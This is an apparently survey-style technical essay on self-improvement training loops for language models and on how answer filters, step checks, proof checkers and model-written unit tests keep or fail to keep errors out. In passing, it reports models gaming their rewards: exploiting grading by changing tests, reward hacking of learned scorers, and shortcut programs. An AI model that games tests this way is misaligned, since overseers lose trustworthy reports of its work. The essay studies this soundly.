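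Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* with a model of 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They first trained it on two million correctly solved addition problems with numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse with the units first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than in the previous round, and the researchers added its answers to the training data unchecked. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

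This partly supports Nakamura and colleagues' claim about human design. Nobody corrected the model's new answers, but people chose a task with an obvious scale of difficulty and lengthened the sums by one digit at a time. The correct short sums also stayed in the training data.

The same approach failed when the numbers were in their normal order, and the model's performance got worse after a few rounds. Reverse addition needs only two digits and a carry at each step, but in normal order the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from the far end of the sum, so the model makes more mistakes on lengths it hasn't seen. Multiplication without filtering also went badly. A model that had learned to multiply 5-digit numbers got only 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit problems right after seven rounds.

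Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, call this failure error avalanching. The model gets some 17-digit sums wrong and trains on them as if they were right. The next model then writes the 18-digit answers, adding new mistakes to the inherited ones. As a simplified illustration, suppose each new length adds wrong answers to 1% of the labels, and errors in one round's labels produce r times as many in the next. The error rate then follows

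e(next) = 1% + r · e

If r is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2%. If r is 1.5, it rises from 1% to 2.5% to 4.75% over the first three rounds, passes 10% in the fifth and reaches 75% in the ninth. The same 1% of new mistakes can therefore do little harm or ruin the model, depending on how readily it learns from them.

In real loops, r depends on the type of mistake. Lee and colleagues found that their model mostly dropped digits near the end of an answer or wrote a digit off by one. They then added errors to the labels at rounds 5 and 20 of reverse addition and ran five more rounds. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, which was higher at round 20 than at round 5, and beyond it accuracy on longer sums crashed. Errors that imitated the model's own mistakes did more damage than random numbers of the right length, probably because dropping digits is a pattern the model can repeat at the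 next length.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how accurate the labels need to be. They trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and one million 11-digit sums. For models that were less than 98% accurate on 11-digit sums, training on more of these self-labeled sums lowered accuracy on both 11-digit and 12-digit sums. For models above 98%, the amount had no clear effect. This suggests that a few percent of systematic errors can matter, but 98% isn't a general threshold, since it comes from one task and one round.

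Below the threshold, the mistakes remain. The model's accuracy on 19-digit sums that it had labelled wrongly fell further as the rounds continued. It could still learn to add longer numbers, apparently by memorising the wrong sums as exceptions. A model's score on harder problems can therefore rise even when the loop has made some of its errors permanent.

Self-consistency checks can delay an error avalanche. In the 2023 experiment, Zhang and Parkes started with a 582-million-parameter model and taught it sums of up to 6 digits with correct answers. It learned both to answer directly and to take one written step that adds the last digits and leaves a shorter sum. The written step worked much better on lengths the model hadn't seen. To label a 7-digit sum, the model repeatedly shortened it by one digit and guessed the answer, until it had five guesses. The majority answer became the label.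 The model then solved the sum again with the two numbers swapped, and the program discarded the problem if the answers differed.

The loop ran for 22 rounds, from 7 to 28 digits, before failing at 29. The final model could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and 0% at 35. A repeat with the same model, starting from 5 digits, reached 21. Previous attempts at self-training had usually stalled within a few rounds.

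Lee and colleagues have since gone further with a simpler check. They noticed that wrong answers to long problems were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With that filter, accuracy on ordinary addition stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

Neither check uses an answer key, but both depend on human knowledge of the task. People know that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, and that longer numbers usually have longer sums. There are few rules like these for essays or advice. Even in arithmetic, the swap test misses any mistake the model makes in both orders.

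### Self-training compared with a supply of true data

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* compared closed and verified loops using a search program rather than a language model. The program tried to identify the rules behind 48 sequences of zeros and ones, starting from the first eight digits of each. In each of 14 cycles, the closed version picked a rule that fitted the evidence, used it to predict another digit and added the prediction to the evidence. The verified versions instead received a true digit from the sequence, either at a random position or at the position where the leading candidate rules disagreed most.

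The closed loop found the correct rule for 2.1% of the sequences, or one in 48. This rose to 87.5% with random true digits and to 100% with well-chosen ones. The well-chosen digits also reduced the average number of cycles from 7.3 to about 5.0.

The "verifier" therefore supplied the correct data instead of judging the program's proposals. A program that receives up to 14 more true digits should identify more rules than one that receives none, so the verified loops' large advantage is weak evidence about language models. The more useful result is that the chosen rule fit the accumulated evidence perfectly in all three versions, so a perfect fit didn't show which loops were learning the true rule.

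## Keeping only solutions whose final answer is known to be right

When every training problem comes with a reference answer, a developer can discard solutions whose final answers don't match it. The model still writes all the reasoning but no longer influences which answer counts as correct, so a common wrong answer can't win, as it can in a majority vote. This is the strongest filter in common use for mathematics, but it checks only the final answer, so it sometimes keeps solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

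### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One round of their loop has five steps:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every training problem.
2. Compare each answer with the reference and delete the solutions that don't match.
3. For the problems the model got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the result, without the hint, if it ends in the correct answer.
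4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Give the problems to the new model and start again.

Step 3 is included because the model would otherwise learn nothing from the problems it fails. Step 4 starts from the original model each time, so a bad habit carries over from one round to the next only if it appears again in the next set of kept solutions.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. When trained to answer without reasoning, GPT-J reached only 60.0%, and GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, which is still poor.

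In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up the method, which they called ReST-EM, using Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the base model again. Accuracy on test problems rose by about 6 points, mostly in the first round. On programming problems, where tests replaced reference answers, a second round lowered test accuracy even though training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the 2,342 training problems.

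They also dropped the hints, which in their preliminary experiments had led to many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from a model that had seen hints in training. Asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, it argued that people wait for flights at the airport, and then answered "train station". That was the reference answer, so the solution passed. Hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

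### How many of the kept solutions are unsound

Let s be the share of attempts in which the model reasons soundly to the right answer, and g the chance that an unsound attempt lands on the right answer anyway. Then

unsound share of kept solutions = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

On a five-option question with s = 0.3, 30 out of 100 attempts are sound. The other 70 are no better than guesses, so a fifth of them, 14, have the right answer. The filter keeps 44 solutions, and 14 of them (32%) are unsound. All 44 have the correct answer, so a developer who measures purity by final answers gets 100%.

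| Answer format | g | Unsound share if s = 0.3 | Unsound share if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 54% | 90% |
| Five options | 0.2 | 32% | 79% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% |

Right answers with wrong reasoning do the most harm to weak models. This is probably part of the reason that Zelikman and colleagues got poor results when they drew more varied samples from GPT-J, while Singh and colleagues got good results with varied samples from much stronger models. With GPT-J, the extra samples contained more of these answers, and on addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless.

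The share of lucky guesses shrinks with each round, though, because the answer filter accepts every sound solution but only a fifth of the guesses. If training reproduces the mix of kept solutions, the five-option model reasons soundly on 68% of its attempts in the second round. Unsound solutions then make up 9% of those kept, and 2% in the round after.

The leak does lasting harm when an unsound method reaches the reference answer more often than a sound one. Suppose a loop trains a model to write programs that answer yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. The reference answers are all correct, and 70% of them are "no". A program that always returns "no" passes 70% of the time, while a program that properly looks for the object passes only 60% of the time because its object detector makes mistakes. If 20% of the programs use the shortcut at the start, 54% use it after ten rounds.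 Accuracy rises from 62% to 65% on the training questions but falls from 58% to 55% on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

### Answers that the model can recall

For problems with numerical answers, g can be far higher than blind guessing would give, because a model may have seen the problem before or may know enough about it to narrow down the answer. Such problems are then not as close to safe as the table implies.

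Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators read solutions with correct final answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In 22 cases an invalid step happened to give the right number, as when crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In another 21, which they call miracle steps, the working was confused or stuck, and then the correct expression appeared with no derivation.

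To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. This rose to 83% for problems where a miracle step had occurred, compared with 63% for problems with other types of flaw. They think memorisation from pre-training is a significant cause, although the experiment can't distinguish a memorised answer from a well-informed guess. Developers could also use this test before training to find and leave out problems the model can already answer without reasoning, since a correct answer to one of these is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was sound.

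Larger models had the same flaw less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had used unsound reasoning for every correct answer. On these questions, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them with unsound reasoning, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with unsound reasoning. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the questions were selected, and stronger models have appeared since.

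*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning across general and specialised models, on both easy and hard benchmarks. Several methods that draw more samples to search for a better solution left these false positives about as common. They most distort the score that measures the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, since one lucky attempt is enough. A loop that samples heavily on hard problems may therefore be less promising than it appears.

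### Visual programs that got worse after the first round

Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, ran a loop much like the one in the photograph example. CodeLlama-7B, an open code-writing model, wrote short programs that call an object detector and other vision models and combine the results. The researchers ran each program on its photograph and kept it if the output matched an answer already in the dataset. The training set had about 10,000 questions, 100 for each question type.

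The first round of training improved the programs, and further rounds made them worse. Khan and colleagues blame programs that reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. Their results fit this explanation, since 15 of the 16 question types they list as having lost accuracy had yes-or-no answers or offered a choice between categories, which a faulty program can get right by chance. They estimate that random yes-or-no programs would earn a reward about 25% of the time, but a random yes-or-no answer matches the correct one half the time, so faulty programs are rewarded more often than they suggest.

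Their repair took very little human work. They looked for question types on which training accuracy was falling, took one failed program from each, and had a person correct its reasoning. There were only about 100 question types, so the person made at most about 100 corrections. Whenever a question of a corrected type came up again, the prompt included the corrected program as an example. With this change the loop kept improving, and the model's score rose from 50.0% to 59.2%, compared with 53.9% for the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo.

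The experiment doesn't show exactly why the repair worked. The repaired loop also put a default example in the prompt for every other question type, and better prompts alone could have helped. The experiment does show that the dataset's answers, which came from outside the model, weren't enough to keep the loop stable. Accuracy fell even on training questions, and selecting shortcuts that reach the right answer can't explain that by itself. Perhaps shortcuts that worked on one type of question spread to types where they didn't.

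### Checking the steps with a program

Instead of a person, a program can check some of the reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, kept a solution only if it passed four checks:

- The final answer matches the reference.
- At least 80% of the sums that the program can find in the text, such as "9 × 5 = 45", are correct when an algebra library recomputes them.
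- No named quantity changes by more than half between mentions that are more than two steps apart.
- Counts are whole numbers and not negative, and parts add up to their total where the program can tell.

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, for five rounds on GSM8K with several filters. In each round the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. Each round continued from the latest model, unlike in STaR. The last column gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems not used in training.

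| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | GSM8K at start | Round 3 | Round 5 | MATH, start to round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 80.5% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 45.5% to 41.4% |
| Matches the majority answer | 47,561 | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 45.5% to 48.0% |
| Matches the reference answer | 46,836 | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 45.5% to 46.2% |
| Passes all four checks | 30,983 | 80.5% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 45.5% to 51.2% |

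Zhang counts a loop as stable until accuracy falls more than one point below its starting level. The unfiltered loop stayed stable for two rounds and the others for all five. This measure doesn't capture the main difference, which is that the answer filter stopped improving accuracy after round 3, while the step filter was still improving it in round 5. Finding out when the step filter stops helping would take a longer run.

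The step checks rejected 34% of the right-answer solutions in the first round. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, but the checks don't establish that. A soundly reasoned solution could fail because the model wrote down a wrong sum and then corrected it, as reasoning models often do, or because a long solution may use "total" for two different things. The pass rates also give some reason for doubt. Among right-answer solutions, 84.1% passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the consistency check and 91.8% the constraint check. If failures on the three checks were independent, 67.3% would pass all three, and 66.3% did. If all three were detecting generally poor reasoning, the same solutions should tend to fail more than one check.

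The checks also let errors through. Under the 80% rule, a solution with five sums passes even if one is wrong, and a solution with no recognisable sums passes the arithmetic check automatically. A model could exploit the second gap by writing less checkable arithmetic, but this didn't happen. Under the step filter, the share of right-answer solutions with no recognisable sums fell from about 22% in the first round to 11.6% by the fifth.

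The filter seems to have helped, though perhaps by favouring tidy, explicit working rather than by removing solutions that were right by luck. The evidence comes from one author, one small model and one training set. Majority voting, which used no reference answers, ended slightly ahead of the answer filter on MATH, so differences of a couple of points there probably mean little.

A program can recompute 9 × 5, but it can't determine whether multiplying was the right step. Developers use a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step, to judge that. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an answer check gives no information about individual steps but is hard to game if it is trustworthy, while a learned scorer gives detailed feedback but can be biased and open to reward hacking. Mang and colleagues instead used a learned model to score the whole solution against a rubric written for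 that problem. They measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a 2024 competition problem was both correct and soundly argued. This rate rose from 26.7% with answer-only rewards to 62.6% with rubrics, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Even with rubrics, the rate was 21.3 points higher when only the final answer had to be correct.

### Proof checkers

Zhang's program checks some of the steps, whereas a proof checker such as Lean checks all of them. A proof checker rejects a miracle step even if the final answer matches, because the derivation itself must be valid. It also rejects text it can't interpret, which Zhang's program accepts.

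The loop is otherwise the same: sample many proofs, keep those the checker accepts, fine-tune and repeat. But it needs more preparation. Zelikman and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned this way from formal problems of increasing difficulty. It relied on problems already translated into Lean, many samples per problem, a second model that estimated the value of partial proofs, and a starting model already trained on a large body of mathematics.

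A mistranslated problem can still get through. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 is defined as 0. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that one quantity never falls below another. If the translation uses natural numbers and says that their difference is at least zero, the statement is true by definition. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

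Questions that ask for an answer are also awkward to formalize. One problem Mang and colleagues examined asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The small model found the right pair, tested it at n = 1 and gave it as the only solution. A careless formal version might require only a proof that this pair works. The checker would then accept a valid proof that leaves out the hard half, showing that no other pair works.

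A loop tends to collect such mistranslations because they are easier to prove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translated statements are accidentally trivial. The model proves 45 of those 50 but only 95 of the 950 faithful ones, which are hard. Of the 140 accepted proofs, 32% are about the wrong statement, although only 5% of the translations were bad. If the same model writes the translations and trains on those that led to a proof, it also learns to mistranslate. The proofs of mistranslated statements are valid, so they don't teach false steps, but they inflate the measured success rate and waste training on trivial problems.

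Wang, Yang and colleagues regard translation into formal statements as the main obstacle to wider use of formal proof. Essays and advice usually can't be translated this way.

### What the choices cost and gain

The largest gain at this step comes from having reference answers at all. In Zhang's experiment, the loop that checked answers finished 12.6 points above the one that checked nothing. The method may not need many problems with known answers. Singh and colleagues got significant gains from a single round on only 1,000 MATH problems, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 problems slightly lowered the score, which they attributed to variance between training runs.

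Choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess takes almost no effort. A developer can often rewrite a yes-or-no question to ask for a number or a name. In the example with s = 0.3, this cuts the unsound share from 54% to under 1%. Returning to the original model each round also takes little effort. When Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the latest model, the results on the training task were similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different programming benchmark.

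Further rounds of generating and training helped less. The larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. Accuracy is still limited even when the checker is perfect. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR also often makes a model's confidence less well calibrated.

Step checks like Zhang's take about ten minutes of processor time per round, so they are worth trying wherever solutions contain arithmetic. A person should still read a sample of the solutions the filter keeps and of those it rejects. Language models aren't yet proven replacements for that reader. In tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues, even GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was unsatisfactory at spotting flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

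## Filtering code with tests the model wrote itself

Code is easier to check than most other things a model writes because a computer can run it. A unit test gives a program an input and compares its output with an expected one, and a loop can keep only the programs that pass every test. Most programming tasks come without tests, so developers often have the model write them. If the model also chose the expected outputs, a pass shows only that the program agrees with the model's reading of the task, though it looks like external verification because the computer runs the tests without any influence from the model.

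### One misreading in both places

A test suite can fail as a filter in two ways. A false positive is a wrong program that passes, and a false negative is a correct program that fails. (Software testers often use "false positive" for the opposite, a test that raises an alarm about correct code.)

One misreading can cause both errors. Suppose the task says: "Posting a parcel of up to 2 kg costs 4 euros. Each further kilogram, or part of a kilogram, costs 1 euro." The model overlooks "or part of a kilogram" and writes this program, in which `int` drops the fraction:

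```python
def postage(kg):
    if kg <= 2:
        return 4
    return 4 + int(kg - 2)
```

It then writes four tests based on the same reading.

| Weight | Expected price in the test | Program's price | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 kg | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2.5 kg | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The wrong program passes all four tests, which together run every line of it. A correct program fails the 2.5 kg test, so the loop would train on the wrong program and discard the correct one. If the model had written only the three less demanding whole-kilogram tests, both programs would have passed, and the filter would have been useless but not harmful.

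This is a general difficulty with generated tests. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test-writing method UTGen, describes a trade-off between inputs hard enough to expose a bug and inputs easy enough for the model to predict the right output. In the example, the only input that could expose the bug is 2.5 kg, which is also the only one whose price the model gets wrong.

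### How often generated tests miss the fault

Even capable models often write tests that expect the wrong behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1, and found that 13.8% to 21.8% of generated tests, depending on the model, asserted behaviour the model had made up. The share was similar whether the model worked from the code or from its written description.

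The harm is greater when the tests repeat the program's own mistake. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three sets of Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers used the benchmark's tests to find programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped any that failed more than half of those tests, and kept the one with the least obvious fault for each task. The model then wrote tests for that faulty program. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program.

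Tests that the model wrote in the same session as the program detected about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone detected about 25%. An agent that writes a skill and then tests it in the same session is in the first situation.

Showing the model the faulty code caused most of the drop. Tests written from both the description and the code had a fault detection rate 13.2 percentage points lower, on average, than tests written from the description alone. Tests written from the code alone did only 1.9 points worse than tests written from both, so a correct description helped very little once the faulty program was in the prompt. Asking the model to reason first, summarise the code or check its own tests didn't close the gap.

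The model missed faults even when it wrote many tests that ran most of the code. With a self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was usually above 95% with or without access to the code. A test triggers a fault when it uses an input on which the faulty and reference programs differ. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults but detected more. The most likely explanation is that the other tests triggered the faults but gave the wrong expected output, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected outputs directly.

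In a training loop, even the better tests would filter out few such faults. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and its tests never reject a correct one. If the tests reject 25% of the wrong programs, 57% of the programs kept are correct, and if they reject 14%, 54% are correct. The real figures should be better, because the study deliberately kept faults that were hard to find. But these are also the faults that would remain in the training data after a filter had removed the obvious ones.

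A fresh session removes the influence of the faulty program but doesn't change how the model tends to interpret what it reads. That may be one reason 75% of the faults still went undetected, though tests would also miss a fault if they never tried an input that exposed it.

### Choosing programs and tests by agreement

*CodeT* (2022), an early method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, tried to get around unreliable tests by looking for agreement among programs. A model wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each task. The prompt for the tests left the function's body blank, so the tests didn't follow any particular program. The method runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the highest-scoring group.

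On HumanEval, this raised the share of problems that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with one submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8%. With only about 10 tests per problem, the share still reached 56.5%. On much harder competition problems, it rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other, but in one task from the paper, 30 wrong programs from a weaker model did. The task asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold, and a common mistake is to accept numbers equal to it. The 61 correct programs passed 218 tests and the 30 wrong ones passed 226, so choosing by tests alone would have picked the wrong programs. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so the larger, correct group won by 13,298 to 6,780.

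The other task asks for a list sorted in ascending or descending order depending on "sum(first index value, last index value)". The intended meaning is to add the first and last numbers, but some programs added the whole list. Three correct programs passed 158 tests and four wrong ones passed 138, but the wrong group won by 552 to 474 because it had one more program.

On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the weaker model had written a correct program but it wasn't in the top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues blamed about 20% of these failures on ambiguous descriptions, untested edge cases and missing import statements, and the rest on the model misunderstanding the task. Models have improved greatly since 2022 and presumably misread fewer simple descriptions, but the scoring rule can still favor a wrong program when many of the model's programs share the same misreading.

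CodeT only selected answers, so a wrong choice affected one problem. A loop that trained on the chosen programs would make a popular misreading more common in the next round, as with majority votes on mathematics answers. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) samples many tests, has the model check its own programs, and then uses the same agreement step to decide which tests to keep. It doesn't need a reference program, but it can fail in the same way, because tests and programs that share a misreading will agree.

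### Training the test-writer and the coder together

If generated tests are weak, a developer can train the model to write better ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. CURE starts from a condition for when generated tests are worth using.

Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, u the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and v the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes only the correct tests, so it passes a random test with probability p. A wrong program passes one with probability pu + (1 − p)v. The difference between the two is

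μ = p(1 − u) − (1 − p)v

This is the t − f of the purity calculation, applied to a single test. With enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong one if μ is positive, and fewer if μ is negative.

In one of the CURE experiments, wrong programs passed 36.5% of correct tests (u) and 9.1% of wrong tests (v) after training. At those rates, μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are correct, so programs can be ranked properly even when most of the tests are wrong. This works because a wrong program rarely produces exactly the wrong output that a wrong test expects. When the model misreads a task the same way in its programs and its tests, the outputs match much more often. If v rises to 90% and u stays the same, more than 59% of the tests have to be correct, and on a misread task they probably won't be. Adding tests would then make the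 wrong ranking more certain. The CURE paper warns that the assumption of a low v can fail for ambiguous tasks and for programs that output only yes or no.

As with the purity formula, a developer can't rely on an average across all tasks, because the theorem assumes that tests are independent and have the same rates.

CURE trains a model on 4,500 problems, using true tests for each problem but no reference programs. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program earns more reward the more true tests it passes, and a program that passes them all counts as correct. If a generated test accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

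Rewarding a test only for accepting correct programs encourages trivial tests. Under this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong tests, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

Training the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 this way raised the accuracy of their tests by an average of 37.8 points across five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points when the models wrote a single program, and by 9.0 when they used their own tests to choose the best of 16. The models therefore improved much more at writing tests than at writing programs, and part of their gain came from choosing among attempts.

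The CURE researchers also trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps with generated tests as the only reward. A 4-billion-parameter model that had been through CURE wrote the tests, and the gains were comparable to those from true tests. This is the most encouraging result for training on generated tests, but it isn't a closed loop, because the tests came from a different model that had already learned from true tests. Flaws in the reward may also take longer than 150 steps to matter.

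*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which trains two models against each other. The test-writer earns reward for exposing faults in the coder's programs, and the coder earns reward for passing the test-writer's tests. A Qwen3-4B trained this way wrote better tests than the much larger GPT-4.1, and scoring programs with its tests gave results close to those from true tests. CURE's gains depend on the true tests supplied with its training problems, so they don't show that a model can learn to correct its own misreadings without outside information.

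### Tests for repairs in real repositories

Generated tests are easy to score when the task is fixing a bug in a large codebase, because a good test should fail on the code before the repair and pass after it. Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned to write both repairs and tests through reinforcement learning with this signal, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kimi-Dev*. The model earned a reward for a repair that passed the project's true tests, and for a test that failed without the true repair and passed with it.

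This reward depends only on how a test performs on two versions of the code, one broken and one properly repaired, so a test can earn it without rejecting a half-finished repair. Suppose the original postage program charged 4 euros for every parcel. That program fails the 5 kg test and the correct one passes, so the test earns the full reward, even though the program that drops part-kilograms also passes.

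Kimi-Dev produced tests like this during training, and Yang, Wang and colleagues document two:

- In Django, a framework for building websites, the task was to add a filter that makes each item of a list safe to display on a web page. The generated test covered only one of the two places it should have checked, and it didn't cover text that a programmer had already marked as safe. The test still earned its reward.
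- In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the task concerned simplifying powers of tensor products. The project's tests include a general power x, while the generated test checked particular cases and not the general rule.

In both cases the tests were correct but covered too little. Yang, Wang and colleagues call such cases occasional and give no rate, but they warn that the test-writer's measured improvement overstates its real improvement. CURE's reward should handle this better if the coder happens to produce the relevant half-finished repair, because it counts how many wrong programs a test rejects.

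The generated tests were still useful for choosing among repairs. Kimi-Dev wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and discarded tests that didn't fail on the unrepaired code. It then picked the repair that made the largest share of failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. The share of issues resolved rose from 48.0% with one repair and one test to 60.4%, which was better than a majority vote among repairs. Choosing with the true tests would have resolved more issues, so the model sometimes picked a wrong repair when it had also written a correct one.

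Tests written by people can also fail to match the task. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team examined training tasks built from real pull requests, which are code changes that programmers propose to a project. An automated pipeline splits each change into a repair and its tests, then checks that the tests fail before the repair and pass after it. This check doesn't establish that the tests match the written task. Some tasks were only a few words long or referred to private chats. Some tests checked functions the task never mentioned, and others required the program to reproduce a typo.

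To find such tasks, the Qwen Team built an agent that explores the repository, reads the tests and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Compared with human labels, its best version had 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity. On whether the tests match, it had 76% precision and 87% recall, so roughly a quarter of the tasks it approved had mismatched tests. That version also had access to the true repair, which a loop without references wouldn't have.

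An internal Qwen model did better after reinforcement learning on tasks filtered by this agent than on unfiltered ones, scoring higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Bad tasks were much more common among those with no successful attempts, so a loop that keeps returning to its hardest problems may be concentrating on broken tests.

The Qwen Team proposes to keep rebuilding the checks as the model improves, combining tests with task filtering and monitoring, because any fixed reward eventually stops guiding the model. Stronger models also learn to exploit the grading process, for example by changing the tests. For work such as web page design, where tests can't measure appearance, the team uses other graders, which rely more on judgement and are harder to verify.

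### Checking the tests themselves

The easiest precaution is to write the tests in a fresh session from the task description, before any program exists. More test inputs also help, but only if the expected outputs are correct. The 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests caught more wrong programs because reference programs supplied the expected outputs. If the postage model priced 1,000 more parcels using its own misreading of the task, every correct program would fail hundreds of tests.

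Extra inputs can be useful even without expected outputs, because a developer can run several of the model's programs on them and look for disagreements. Programs that round part-kilograms down and programs that round them up agree on every whole weight but disagree at 2.5 kg. A person then only has to give the correct price of a 2.5 kg parcel to settle which group is right. The comparison won't reveal a misreading that all the programs share.

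Mutation testing measures whether a test suite is sensitive enough. A tool plants small bugs in a program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. The kill rate is the percentage of mutants on which at least one test fails. Four changes to the postage program show both what this measures and what it misses:

| Change | Result of the four tests |
|---|---|
| `kg <= 2` becomes `kg <= 3` | All pass, so the suite misses the bug |
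| `kg - 2` becomes `kg - 3` | The 5 kg test fails |
| `4 + int` becomes `4 - int` | The 5 kg test fails |
| `int` becomes a function that rounds up | The 2.5 kg test fails |

The kill rate is 75%. One mutant survives because no test uses a weight between 2.5 and 5 kg, and adding a 3 kg test with an expected price of 5 euros raises the rate to 100%. But the mutant that rounds up corrects the program, and killing it counts toward the rate. Mutation testing assumes that the starting program is correct, so a suite can reach 100% even when the program and its tests share a misreading.

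The kill rate is still a better guide than line coverage. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system at Meta that plants bugs and has a language model write tests to catch them. Engineers accepted more than 70% of the tests, across thousands of Android classes. Many of the accepted tests covered no new lines but substantially improved the kill rate. The code being tested was already in use, so it was a more reasonable starting point than a program the model has just written.

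When a trusted reference program is available, the model only needs to suggest test inputs, because the reference can calculate the expected outputs. *ATGen* (2025), another method for training test-writers, keeps a correct program for every problem. It reports the share of generated tests whose expected output matches the reference, and the attack rate, which is the share that match and also make a buggy program fail. Developers need both figures because a test that checks only the easiest input can have the correct expected output and still catch no bugs. The reference can be slow or clumsy, but it has to come from somewhere other than the model, or it may contain the same misreading of the problem.

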